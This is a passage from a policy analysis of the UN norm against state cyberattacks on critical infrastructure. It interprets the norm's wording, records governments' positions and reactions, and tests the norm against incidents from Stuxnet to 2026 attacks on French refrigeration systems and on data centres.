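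Cuba objected that voluntary norms depend on political will, and that governments can manipulate a notion of "supposedly good behavior" to suit their interests. It also denied that the norms are universally accepted, since not every member state took part in the expert groups. Cuba, Iran and Vanuatu were not among the 20 governments represented in the 2015 group, but Vanuatu, speaking at the same meeting as Cuba, said that every state in the room had agreed to the norms. Vanuatu is right about the later endorsements, which Cuba and Iran did not block, though a state may join a consensus without liking the text.

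### "Intentionally damages"

This phrase excludes spying, because copying a file does no damage, and it excludes accidents. If an engineer testing a network remotely trips a foreign power station's safety system by mistake, the state responsible may owe an apology and perhaps compensation, but it has not intentionally damaged anything.

The norm is harder to apply when a state intends to cause damage, but not to critical infrastructure. Suppose its code is meant to wipe the computers of a foreign arms company and spreads from there to a hospital. It is unclear from the text whether intending to cause damage somewhere is enough, or whether the attacker must have meant to hit critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's explanation of the norm leaves out intention. Under that reading, states should refrain from activities that "could damage" critical infrastructure, which would cover the hospital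 but differs from what the experts wrote.

It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies only to "damages" or also to "otherwise impairs". If it applies only to "damages", a state could breach the norm by causing a power cut that it never intended. The word "otherwise" makes this reading unlikely. It presents damage as one of several ways to impair a service, so the same requirement of intent should apply to all of them.

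It is also debatable whether corrupted or deleted data counts as damage. In July, Israel urged caution about applying rules made for the physical world to data, arguing that data has no meaningful physical form. The Red Cross stressed that recent operations had damaged or destroyed civilian data and disabled infrastructure without any physical damage. The disagreement matters more for the law of armed conflict than for norm 13(f), which also covers impairment.

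### "Otherwise impairs the use and operation"

An attacker can stop a service without breaking a machine. Kastelic's study for UNIDIR, *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, gives the example of the 2007 attacks on Estonia. They did no physical damage to the country's networks, but they kept people from banking online, where 97 per cent of the country's bank transactions took place. If a state had conducted the attacks, they would easily fit these words.

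Tonga told the plenary that criminals had used ransomware to encrypt its national health information system the year before, and that the incident had tested the norms on critical infrastructure "in the real world". But Tonga did not accuse any state, and norm 13(f) applies only to what states do or support, so the incident was a better test of the norm on helping victims.

The norm sets no minimum for the length or seriousness of an impairment. Read literally, it covers a ten-minute interruption of a water company's billing, provided the interruption was unlawful. Governments are unlikely to complain about such a minor interruption, and the requirement of illegality excludes many trivial cases. The norm's omission of hidden access that an intruder has planted but not used is more serious. The service keeps running, so nothing is impaired. If an engineer has to switch the system off to remove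 the access, one could argue that the intruder caused that interruption, but the norm's wording alone is not enough to support that argument.

### "To provide services to the public"

The norm does not require public ownership. A private electricity company serves the public as much as a state-owned one, and Canada pointed out that non-governmental bodies own and run many of the systems behind its public services.

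It is less clear whether the norm protects a naval base, a weapons laboratory or a computer centre that works for one company. Such facilities might be vital to a country without providing a service to its public. The answer depends on whether the norm's final phrase, "to provide services to the public", applies to the whole sentence or only to part of it.

The phrase "to provide services to the public" could apply only to "use and operation". The norm would then cover damage to any critical infrastructure, but impairment only where the public loses a service. Or the phrase could describe critical infrastructure throughout the sentence, in which case the norm would not protect a facility without a public service, even from physical destruction. ICT4Peace takes the second view when it summarises the norm as protecting civilian infrastructure on which the public depends. The 2021 working group's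 report also refers to infrastructure "supporting essential services to the public". The first view fits the grammar slightly better, because "to provide services" states the purpose of the use and operation.

Vanuatu depends on a warning network for natural hazards, an emergency broadcast system and computers that coordinate relief across 83 islands. It invited other governments to affirm, in their statements and by their conduct, that the norms on critical infrastructure cover such systems. Such affirmations would be a useful way to develop the norm, because they need no new text.

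### Who decides what is critical

The 2021 guidance leaves each state to decide which infrastructure is critical. Kastelic notes that there is no internationally agreed definition. Most lists include energy, transport, health, water, finance and telecommunications. A country that depends on tourism may include that too, and Kastelic cites Mauritius as an example.

Countries also draw up their lists in different ways. Under South Africa's 2019 law, the test is whether the infrastructure is essential to the economy, national security, public safety or the continuous provision of public services. Ghana has designated 13 sectors of critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems and networks that essential services depend on. Canada's new cybersecurity law places duties on designated operators in finance, telecommunications and energy. Kiribati told the plenary that it was identifying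 its critical infrastructure for the first time, at a time when its connection to the world depends largely on one submarine cable and some satellite links.

Governments mostly write such lists to regulate their own companies, not to warn foreign attackers. A company on the list may have to run a security programme and report incidents, within 72 hours in Canada's case. A government may leave a sector out to spare its companies the expense, even though it would be outraged if another state attacked that sector. The Canadian law, as Canada's delegate described it, does not cover hospitals, but Canada named ransomware attacks on hospitals among the problems it most wants the thematic groups to discuss. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a domestic list includes everything the state considers critical.

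If the victim decides what is critical, an attacker needs a way to know what the victim has decided. Kastelic recommends that states share their definitions and designations to build confidence. Sharing the definition of a sector carries little risk. A list of individual plants would be more precise, but a hostile government could learn from it which plants matter most. States are therefore likely to publish categories without listing individual sites, and disputes will arise over whether a particular building belongs to a category.

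Norm 13(f) does not limit what a state can designate as critical infrastructure, so a government could declare its entire economy critical. The practical limit is whether others take the designation seriously, and they are more likely to if it was published years before an attack rather than just after one.

### Protecting one's own and helping others

Two companion norms concern the same infrastructure. Under one of them, norm 13(g), states should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure from ICT threats, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm G*. The guidance leaves the choice of measures to each state, but it encourages a scale for classifying incidents by seriousness, and cross-border cooperation where one country hosts infrastructure that others rely on. Kastelic illustrates the need for such cooperation with an accident in November 2006, when a failure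 in Germany's electricity grid caused power shortages in 20 countries and affected about 15 million households.

Under norm 13(h), states should respond to requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure. Kastelic distinguishes requests for mitigation from requests for assistance. If attackers use servers in one country to disable a hospital in another, the victim state can ask the country with the servers to stop the attack or limit its spread, which is mitigation. It can also ask a third country for experts, equipment or spare capacity, which is assistance. Assistance need not involve any action against the attack itself and could include treating the hospital's patients elsewhere.

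These requests have an advantage over a complaint under 13(f) because the victim does not have to know who is responsible. After receiving a request, a government can also no longer truthfully say that it did not know about the servers, and if it does nothing, it may be knowingly allowing the use of its territory. South Africa takes this view in legal terms, saying that a state that learns of harmful activity coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it.

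For a poor country, norms 13(g) and (h), on protecting its own critical infrastructure and helping other states whose infrastructure is attacked, may be more valuable than 13(f). Tonga thanked the partners who had helped it quickly after the attack on its health system. A state can follow 13(f) simply by refraining from attacks, which costs nothing, but to follow 13(g) it has to build defences. Botswana said that the debate about new norms was secondary to the digital divide, since developing countries cannot protect critical infrastructure without the technical and institutional capacity.

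### Existing norms or binding rules

Many of the delegations that spoke in July, and not only Western ones, wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing others. They included the EU, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Malaysia and the 15 Pacific states that Tonga spoke for.

Ireland argued on legal grounds that calls for new binding rules were premature, because it saw gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no evidence so far of significant gaps in the law itself. Ukraine argued that binding rules do not guarantee compliance, since Russia violates the UN Charter, which is binding. France complained that the keenest supporters of a new treaty are the states violating existing law. That is a fair criticism of their sincerity, but it does not show that a treaty would be a bad idea.

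Kiribati gave the most practical objection. The three people it had sent to New York were together responsible for its national cybersecurity, incident response and legal work. It said that three years of negotiations on the UN convention against cybercrime had taken up nearly all its delegation's capacity and had not made its networks "one day better defended". It did not reject binding rules permanently, but it wanted to learn to apply the existing law first.

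Russia argues that only binding norms can guarantee compliance and remove differences of interpretation. It wants a convention on international information security and has circulated an outline of one. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that follows the talks, called progress towards binding obligations the mechanism's most important function. The second working group drafted a voluntary checklist of practical steps. Russia opposes turning it into a way for some states to report to others, and wants it to include a rule from the 2018 resolution that states must provide evidence when they accuse another state of a cyberattack.

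Iran bases its case partly on the mechanism's mandate, which allows for both new norms and new legal obligations. Iran complained that states were making progress on the checklist while no comparable process existed for new norms, and asked the chair to compile the proposals into a draft. It also cited recent American and Israeli cyber operations against Iranian infrastructure, which it said had accompanied military attacks and revealed gaps in the rules. It listed data security, the accountability of private companies and the use of ICTs for economic coercion as areas for new norms, and pointed to the cybercrime convention as proof that existing law was not enough. The convention shows that states can still agree on a treaty about ICTs, but it deals with crime, while a treaty on sabotage by governments would require states to limit their own conduct.

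Cuba wants a treaty with permanent monitoring. It also worries that if a cyberattack can count as an armed attack under existing law, a state can claim self-defence and respond with bombs, perhaps on the basis of a false accusation. This is a serious concern for a weak state with a powerful adversary, and it helps explain why some governments resist the automatic application of law that appears to protect them.

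Making norm 13(f) binding would change little. Russia is right that a binding rule is normally stronger than a voluntary one, because a victim can answer a breach with countermeasures. But on the narrow reading, an operation breaches norm 13(f) only if it also breaks international law, so the victim already has whatever remedies the law provides. A treaty that repeated the 2015 wording would therefore prohibit nothing new. It also would not settle the differences of interpretation, since governments still dispute the meaning of "force" in the UN Charter, which has bound them since 1945. A treaty would add something only if it removed the reference to existing law or replaced it with a list of prohibited acts.

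Russia's rule on evidence would have a more noticeable effect. It would discourage careless accusations. Indonesia, which is not a close partner of Russia in these talks, also asked for objective and transparent attribution. But the rule would also protect skilled attackers, because a victim often cannot prove its case in public without revealing how it detected the intrusion.

Some states take a position between keeping the existing norms and adding new ones. Brazil sees no contradiction between carrying out old norms and adopting new ones, or between voluntary norms and binding rules, as long as every state can take part and agree. Thailand supports the existing norms and is open to discussing more, provided poorer states can carry them out. Because the mechanism works by consensus, only these middle positions have much chance of producing a new text, and the wording of 13(f) will probably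 stay the same for years.

### China's position

China belongs to the group of like-minded states, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, that Nicaragua spoke for in the working group in 2025. In July 2026 China called Russia's proposed convention a very good basis for discussion. But Russia mainly wants to make rules binding, while China offered a programme of new norms on AI and cybersecurity, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains.

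China's proposal on critical infrastructure is broader than norm 13(f). China said that states should not use cyber means to damage other countries' critical infrastructure, and mentioned energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government. In the transcript, the proposal has no exception for lawful operations. China also wants to forbid the theft of important data from such infrastructure. Its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security already asked states to oppose both damage and theft. A ban on such theft would prohibit some spying, which 13(f) does not prohibit and which most governments, presumably including China's, practise.

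China is more cautious about applying the law of armed conflict. It told the plenary that cyber conflict makes it hard to tell war from peace and civilians from combatants, and that the involvement of technology companies in wars makes it harder still. Earlier in the same debate, Switzerland had argued on behalf of 33 states that failing to apply this law leaves civilians less protected. The disagreement affects norm 13(f) because states cannot tell which wartime operations the norm covers unless they know which are lawful.

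### Stuxnet under norm 13(f)

States agreed on the norm in 2015, so the United States and Israel could not have violated it with Stuxnet in 2009. Asking whether Stuxnet would have violated the norm is still a good test of the text, because so much is known about what the code did.

The United States and Israel meet the condition that a state must conduct or knowingly support the activity, if the usual attribution to them is correct. If the Dutch intelligence service recruited the engineer who brought the code into Natanz, the Netherlands supported the operation, but not knowingly if, as Cyber Daily reported, the service did not know what the code was for. The norm does not settle whether a service that suspects an ally's purpose and chooses not to ask is knowingly supporting the operation.

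To breach the norm, the operation also had to be contrary to international law. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force, and Roscini found no valid excuse for it. Ney's own test, which compares the damage with that of a missile, gives the same result, since a missile that broke several hundred centrifuges would certainly count as force. A defender could cite Fidler's point that governments did not treat Stuxnet as force. However, Brazil said in July that a lack of formal protest cannot be interpreted as acquiescence. Stuxnet probably met the condition, but a government that denies this can also deny that the norm was breached.

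The attackers clearly intended to damage the centrifuges. The code also infected roughly 100,000 other computers, but its destructive part stayed inactive on them, so even someone who reads the norm strictly would have trouble finding intentional damage to critical infrastructure outside Natanz.

It would have been up to Iran to decide whether Natanz was critical infrastructure, and Iran would surely have said it was. Iran's opponents would have answered that the Security Council had ordered it to suspend enrichment, and that a state cannot claim special protection for work it has no right to do. Norm 13(f) contains no exception for such work. Other governments could still have found the designation unconvincing, and their reaction to Stuxnet suggests that many would have.

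The phrase "to provide services to the public" is the hardest part of the norm to apply to Natanz. In 2009 the plant produced about 57 kilograms of enriched uranium a month but no electricity. Iran could have described it as part of a future power supply, but stopping it would not have cut off any household's electricity. If the phrase limits only the part of the norm about impairment, the lack of a public service does not matter, because Stuxnet caused damage. If it limits the whole norm, Natanz falls outside it. The Bushehr power station would have qualified on either reading, but Stuxnet only infected staff computers there.

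So Stuxnet would probably have breached the norm, if one accepts Iran's right to designate the plant as critical infrastructure and reads the norm's final phrase narrowly. A lawyer for the attackers could reasonably have disputed both points.

Fast16 is a clearer case. An Iranian diplomat who had known about it would have struggled to bring it under norm 13(f), because it broke no machine and a laboratory that simulates nuclear explosions provides no service to the public. On Ney's view, corrupting the laboratory's calculations may not have violated international law at all. Yet Fast16 may have wasted as much of the programme's engineering time as the broken centrifuges did.

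## Attacks on infrastructure since 2015 and how states answered them

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to be guided by the expert report that contained norm 13(f). On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, whose expert had helped to agree the norm that summer. Governments have since accused one another of many more attacks on infrastructure. Their statements show how much they use the norm when responding to actual damage.

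### The Ukrainian power cuts

The hackers emailed malicious attachments to employees of Ukrainian energy companies, stole administrators' passwords and used them to get into the substation network, according to NATO CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. They hit three regional distributors within 30 minutes. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS, an American training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing warnings. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. NDTV, citing an American investigation, reported that the sites were still running under constraints more than two months later. On 17 December 2016 a second attack cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv for roughly an hour.

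Ukrainian officials accused Russia's security services shortly after the first attack. Allied governments helped to investigate but took years to make the same accusation in public. Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in February 2020. That October the UK Foreign Office's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* gave a probability of at least 95 per cent that one GRU unit, 74455, had carried out a series of attacks.

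US prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers in the same month. According to SecureWorld (2020), Assistant Attorney General John Demers called the two power cuts the first known destructive attacks on civilian critical infrastructure. His description leaves out Stuxnet, perhaps because American officials do not regard a uranium plant as civilian infrastructure. He also had good reason not to mention Stuxnet, since it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

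A deliberate power cut is among the attacks that best fit the wording of norm 13(f), but no government is known to have cited the norm at the time.

### NotPetya

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to much of the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data by paying. In Ukraine it interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro, according to the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* put the losses of three victims at nearly a billion dollars.

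Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia in mid-February 2018, seven and a half months after the attack. The White House warned of "international consequences" (Meyer, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, 2018), and the United States announced sanctions a month later. Russia's embassy in London replied that no evidence supported the accusation (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018).

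*Limiting Viral Spread*, a Leiden University paper (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021), points out that none of the accusers formally said NotPetya had violated international law, though some came close. Estonia's foreign minister said the attack showed disrespect for Ukraine's sovereignty and called on Russia to follow international law in cyberspace (*Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine*, The Baltic Times, 2018). A British minister also spoke of "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" (quoted in *UK Government*, Infosecurity Magazine). But the British attorney general said later that year that he saw no general rule of sovereignty against cyber intrusions, so the minister was probably not accusing Russia of breaking one.

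### Viasat and Albania

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat, with code that wiped modems and routers. The damage spread to other countries, and 5,800 wind turbines in Germany became unreachable, according to Security Affairs.

On 10 May, 75 days after the attack, the EU and its allies blamed Russia. According to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022), this was the first time the EU had attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state. The Polish Foreign Ministry's *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* called Russia's cyber activity a flagrant contradiction of both international law and the norms of responsible state behaviour, which went further than anyone had over NotPetya.

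Poland did not say which law it meant. The omission matters because the targets, as Poland noted, included Ukraine's armed forces. The invasion was illegal, but the law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately, and a network that an army uses can be a lawful target. Russia could have argued on that basis that norm 13(f) did not apply, but it denied responsibility instead.

Albania's case was simpler because it was not at war. On 15 July 2022 a cyberattack destroyed government data and disrupted public services. The White House blamed Iran 54 days later and warned of a "troubling precedent" (Watson, 2022, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack Against Albania*). It cited the norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, norm 13(f), and added that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical infrastructure. This is one of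 the clearest uses of the norm by any government. It also follows the principle that each state decides which infrastructure is critical, although the public learned of Albania's decision only after the attack. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran on the day of the White House statement.

### Iran as victim and as suspect

In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published a video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire at a plant in Khuzestan, and said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. The plant's operator halted production for a time, though its chief executive said it had prevented structural damage. If the video is genuine, this is one of the few attacks since Stuxnet in which code physically damaged industrial equipment. Israeli journalists linked the group to Israel, which has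 not acknowledged any role. Governments outside Iran paid little attention to the attack.

Iran may have lacked the evidence for a formal accusation. After an attack on its petrol stations in October 2021, a senior official told Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, that Iran was "still unable to say forensically" who was responsible, though he believed it was Israel, the United States and their agents.

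The record of the Iran wars is even less complete. During the 12 days of fighting in June 2025, Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state bank with military ties. It also destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency held by an Iranian exchange. In June 2026, four of Iran's largest banks were reportedly out of service for more than nine days. No government has published evidence of who was responsible. At the UN that July, Iran presented American and Israeli cyber operations as proof of gaps in the rules.

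French investigators blame Iran for the best-documented attack of 2026, which took place in France. On the night of 11 October, hackers took control of refrigeration systems in supermarkets and smaller food businesses. They switched on continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50 degrees Celsius, according to Xinhua's *Le MAE français menace de prendre des mesures contre l'Iran* (2026). *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack hit about 700 sites and started at least 15 fires. *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, from the government website Vie publique, valued the lost food at tens of millions of euros, while a French broadcaster estimated losses of several million. The hackers also targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

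On 9 November, after four weeks, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A five-page report by French security agencies cited Persian text in the attackers' files, as well as tools and servers they had used to scout other industrial equipment. It named the unit as Shahid Kaveh, better known as CyberAv3ngers, and published pictures of its alleged commanders. The United States had already blamed the unit for attacks on American water utilities in 2023. France summoned the Iranian ambassador, prosecutors sought international arrest warrants, and Barrot promised European travel bans and asset freezes. France wanted the sanctions within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions*.

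Iran called the accusation malicious and baseless and said it would defend itself against "illegal foreign activities", according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026). The link to the wars is uncertain because French investigators consider the attack part of a campaign against French interests that goes back at least six years, well before the fighting began.

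Norm 13(f) is also hard to apply to supermarket fridges. France counts food among its vital sectors, but few people would have listed a village butcher's cold room as critical infrastructure. A second wave of attacks in early November hit at least 11 European countries, including three sites of France's national blood service. It would be much easier to argue that those sites are critical, but the French report did not attribute that wave to anyone.

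### The cases compared

| Attack | Main effect | Who blamed whom | Delay | Response | Norm or law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power distributors, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for 1–6 hours | Ukraine, later Britain and the US, blamed Russia | Ukraine: short; Britain: 4 years 2 months | US criminal charges in 2020 | None known at the time |
| Kyiv power supply, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city without power for an hour | Britain and the US blamed Russia | Britain: 3 years 2 months | Same US charges | None known at the time |
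| NotPetya, June 2017 | Nearly $1 billion lost by three victims alone | Britain, the US and allies blamed Russia | 7½ months | US sanctions, later charges | Sovereignty and law in general terms |
| Viasat, February 2022 | 5,800 German wind turbines unreachable, outages in Ukraine | The EU, the US and allies blamed Russia | 75 days | Joint condemnation | UN norms and law in general terms |
| Iranian steel companies, June 2022 | Three companies targeted, production halted at one | Predatory Sparrow claimed it; journalists suspected Israel | No formal attribution | None known | None known |
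| Albanian government networks, July 2022 | Data destroyed, public services disrupted | Albania and the US blamed Iran | 54 days | Albania cut diplomatic ties | Norm on critical infrastructure |
| Iranian banks, June 2025 and June 2026 | In 2026, four banks out of service for over nine days | Predatory Sparrow claimed the 2025 attack | No formal attribution | Iran called for new norms | Iran spoke of gaps in the rules |
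| French refrigeration, October 2026 | About 700 sites hit, at least 15 fires | France blamed Iran | 4 weeks | Ambassador summoned, arrest warrants sought, EU sanctions proposed | None in the minister's reported remarks |

Western governments now assign blame for attacks much more quickly. Better forensic work is part of the reason, and the French also had a known suspect. But Ukraine accused Russia soon after the first power cut, so its allies' long silence probably reflected reluctance as well as doubt. The French delay is not strictly comparable with the British one, because a victim has more reason to hurry than an ally does.

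These responses help explain why governments so rarely say which international rule an attack broke. Albania could break off relations, and France can refuse entry to Iranian officers, without showing that Iran violated international law. Criminal charges rest on the prosecuting state's own law. No government in these cases publicly justified its response as a countermeasure, which would have required it to say which international obligation the other state had breached.

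It is doubtful whether these penalties deter anyone. The United States had offered up to $10 million for information on six officials linked to the attacks on its water utilities, and France now blames their unit for the refrigeration attack. *Beyond Denial* (2025), a paper from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that attackers must expect punishment that outweighs what they hope to gain. It adds that governments avoid harsh penalties for spying because they do not want to face the same penalties for their own spying. That explains leniency towards spying better than leniency towards sabotage.

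### Access without damage

In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied it. That year ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, protested about reports of malicious code in civilian power grids. Without naming a state, it said installing such code was contrary to the 2015 norm. In *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (October 2019), it asked all governments with offensive capabilities to promise publicly to respect the norm.

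The protest was reasonable as policy, but it relied on a weak reading of norm 13(f). The norm would forbid sending the command that opens the circuit breakers, but it does not cover the years of work that make the command possible, or the hidden code itself, while the grid keeps working.

The best-known example of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to a group of hackers it linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said the group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. It mostly used tools already present on the victims' computers, which made it hard to notice. The agencies found that the targets made little sense for spying, and concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt the services in a crisis or war. China called the accusations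 disinformation, and one of its cybersecurity agencies attributed the activity to a criminal ransomware gang.

Smaller powers also appear to prepare attacks on infrastructure. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran reportedly prepared attacks on American and European electricity grids, water plants, transport and banks, according to the Israeli research institute INSS (2024).

Other rules only partly fill the gap. A state that regards every unauthorised intrusion as a violation of sovereignty can call hidden access unlawful, but Ney and the British attorney general do not accept such a rule. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, but undiscovered code is not a threat, because a threat has to reach the person it is meant to influence. The American operation came closer to being a threat when officials described it to a newspaper.

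States could close the gap by agreeing not to place disruptive code in one another's civilian infrastructure. But an intruder who copies a power company's network plans needs much the same access as one who intends to switch off the power. The Stimson Center notes that even defensive work inside foreign networks is often indistinguishable from preparation for an attack. A ban on access would therefore restrict espionage, which the large cyber powers want to continue. They would more readily accept a ban limited to disruptive code, but a group that uses the victim's own tools, as Volt Typhoon did, may never need to install any.

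### Careful and careless code

In their statements about NotPetya, governments objected at least as much to how it spread as to what it hit. Britain condemned its "indiscriminate design", and the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate". Kaminska and colleagues compared NotPetya with Stuxnet to see whether investigators can tell from the code how much care an attacker took.

NotPetya's makers hid a backdoor in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies across Ukraine used to file their taxes, while Stuxnet's makers started from Natanz and a few organisations connected with it. NotPetya stole passwords from a computer's memory and used them to log in to others on the same network, so it could infect even fully updated machines. It also exploited a flaw in unpatched versions of Windows.

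The decisive difference between the two attacks was that NotPetya destroyed data on whatever computer it reached, while Stuxnet did nothing destructive outside its target. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but suffered no damage. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, said it felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had overseen the code.

Part of the evidence against NotPetya is ambiguous. The altered software update collected the registration numbers of the companies that installed it, which Kaminska and colleagues read as a sign that the attackers wanted the code to spread widely. But the attackers could also have used those numbers to target particular companies and spare the rest. That arguably makes their conduct worse, because they may have had the means to limit the damage and not used it. Stuxnet's makers were not entirely careful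 either. They could probably have made the code delete itself from computers that were not the target, but they chose not to.

Kaminska and colleagues propose a new norm under which states would design operations to avoid indiscriminate damage and review them before launch. Carelessness would count as a breach even if the attacker never meant the code to spread. The idea comes from the law of armed conflict, which forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not apply to most peacetime operations. The proposal has some support. Switzerland raised the problem of cyber tools used at random in 2020, and Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands wanted the working group's report to mention the risks of automation. The point went into the chair's summary instead because not every state agreed to it.

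Both Stuxnet and Fast16 would pass the main test of such a norm. A government that adopted it without also keeping norm 13(f) would in effect allow attackers to break a rival's machines, provided they broke only the right ones.

The cases suggest that victims object to being attacked, however careful the attacker was, while other governments object mainly when the damage reaches them or the victim is an ally. The refrigeration attack used settings specific to cooling equipment, and France still called it unprecedented in scale and aggression. The effects of NotPetya and the Viasat attack reached other countries, and governments issued joint statements within months. The power cuts affected only Ukraine, and Britain waited years to assign blame. Hardly anyone protested the attack on the steel companies, which was narrowly targeted and hit a country with few allies in the West.

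It is hard to tell whether Western governments condemned attacks such as NotPetya because they spread uncontrollably or because they cost Western companies money, since the same attacks did both. A careless attack that harmed only countries outside the Western alliances would help separate the two explanations. If Western governments condemned it as strongly as they condemned NotPetya, the spread itself must matter to them.

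### Do the violations refute the norm?

One view is that norm 13(f) is dead because states have broken it repeatedly since the day the General Assembly endorsed the report that contains it. If so, accusations should become routine and then fade as governments lose interest in the rule, and accused states should gradually stop denying attacks and either defend them or ignore the complaints. The opposing view is that the norm is alive because victims cite it and the accused deny breaking it. If so, citations should become more frequent and more precise, denials should continue, and states should eventually show some restraint.

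The record of citations favours the second view. No government is known to have invoked the norm over the 2015 power cuts. In 2022 Poland cited the UN norms over the attack on Viasat, and the United States cited the norm on critical infrastructure over the attack on Albania. Ukraine cited norm 13(f) against Russia in July 2026. That same month France invoked the UN framework over spying, which norm 13(f) does not cover. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* said that Russian hacking was contrary to principles Russia had endorsed.

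The denials are weak evidence that the accused states feel bound by the norm. Russia said that there was no evidence for the NotPetya accusation, and Iran called the French one baseless. But states also deny spying, which many of them consider lawful, because an admission invites retaliation and reveals how they work. An accused state would provide stronger evidence if it admitted an operation but argued that the target was not critical infrastructure, or that the law allowed an exception. It would then be accepting that it had to justify the operation under the norm.

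Restraint is the hardest prediction to check, because no list of attacks includes those that a government considered and rejected. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that more than 130 countries and territories have experienced some form of cyber disruption, which hardly suggests that the norm works. Volt Typhoon's hackers spent years inside American utilities and, as far as is known, never cut off any service. China may have held back because of the norm, but it is at least as likely that it was saving the access for a war or feared American retaliation.

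A better test of whether states value the norm is which victims they defend. In these cases, governments cited it on behalf of themselves or friendly states, and no Western government is known to have cited it in defence of Iran's steel companies or banks. If one did, it would be strong evidence that states value the norm for more than its use against adversaries. So far, the norm has given victims and their allies a shared basis for accusations, but there is little sign that it has stopped a state from attacking an adversary's infrastructure.

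## Data centres as protected infrastructure and as targets in 2026

Norm 13(f) protects critical infrastructure, and each state decides what that includes. Britain, the European Union, the United States and China all treat at least some data centres as critical, but their main legal texts have no separate category for sites that train AI models. In 2026, armed forces in two wars attacked data centres with drones, and the norm does not cover drone attacks.

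### Which data centres count as critical

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a category that already included energy and water. Its announcement mentioned the health records and financial data they hold. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would regulate data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A large AI training site would be covered because of its capacity, regardless of what its computers were doing.

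The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, regulates companies that provide data-centre or cloud services and places them among its highly critical sectors. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. An AI developer that rents space for training would therefore rely on a regulated provider, but one that trains in its own data centre might fall outside this category.

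American law defines critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum divides these systems into 16 sectors. Data centres are not a sector of their own, though information technology and communications are. China's 2021 regulations similarly cover important networks and information systems, in sectors from public communications to the defence industry, whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public interest. Chinese regulators choose the systems and notify the operators, but the regulations do not require them to publish their choices.

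The American and Chinese tests for critical infrastructure fit an AI training site better than the UN norm's wording does, because a site can be vital to national security without serving the public. But a foreign government could not tell from any of these texts whether a particular site counts as critical infrastructure.

A week after Iran's first strikes in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to treat data centres as critical infrastructure, spread them out geographically and stop relying on cybersecurity alone. The last two recommendations would have helped more in 2026 than the first, because the duty to report intrusions that comes with critical infrastructure status does not protect a data centre from drones.

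### Cloud sites and training sites

A cloud data centre rents out computing power and storage, so its customers quickly notice when it fails. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes a 2021 fire at a French data centre that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. A cloud data centre fits the norm's final phrase, "to provide services to the public", about as well as a power station does.

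A site used only for training provides no service to the public. Its chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers that make up a model, which the developer then copies to other computers for people to use. If a saboteur stopped the training, the public could keep using the previous model and might never learn why the next one was late.

How much this matters depends on what the norm's final phrase limits. If it limits only the part about impairment, the norm covers an unlawful cyber operation that burns out a training site's chips, but not one that delays or corrupts the training and leaves the equipment intact. If it limits the whole norm, neither operation is covered. A government could argue that the model will serve the public later, but Iran could have argued the same about the enriched uranium at Natanz.

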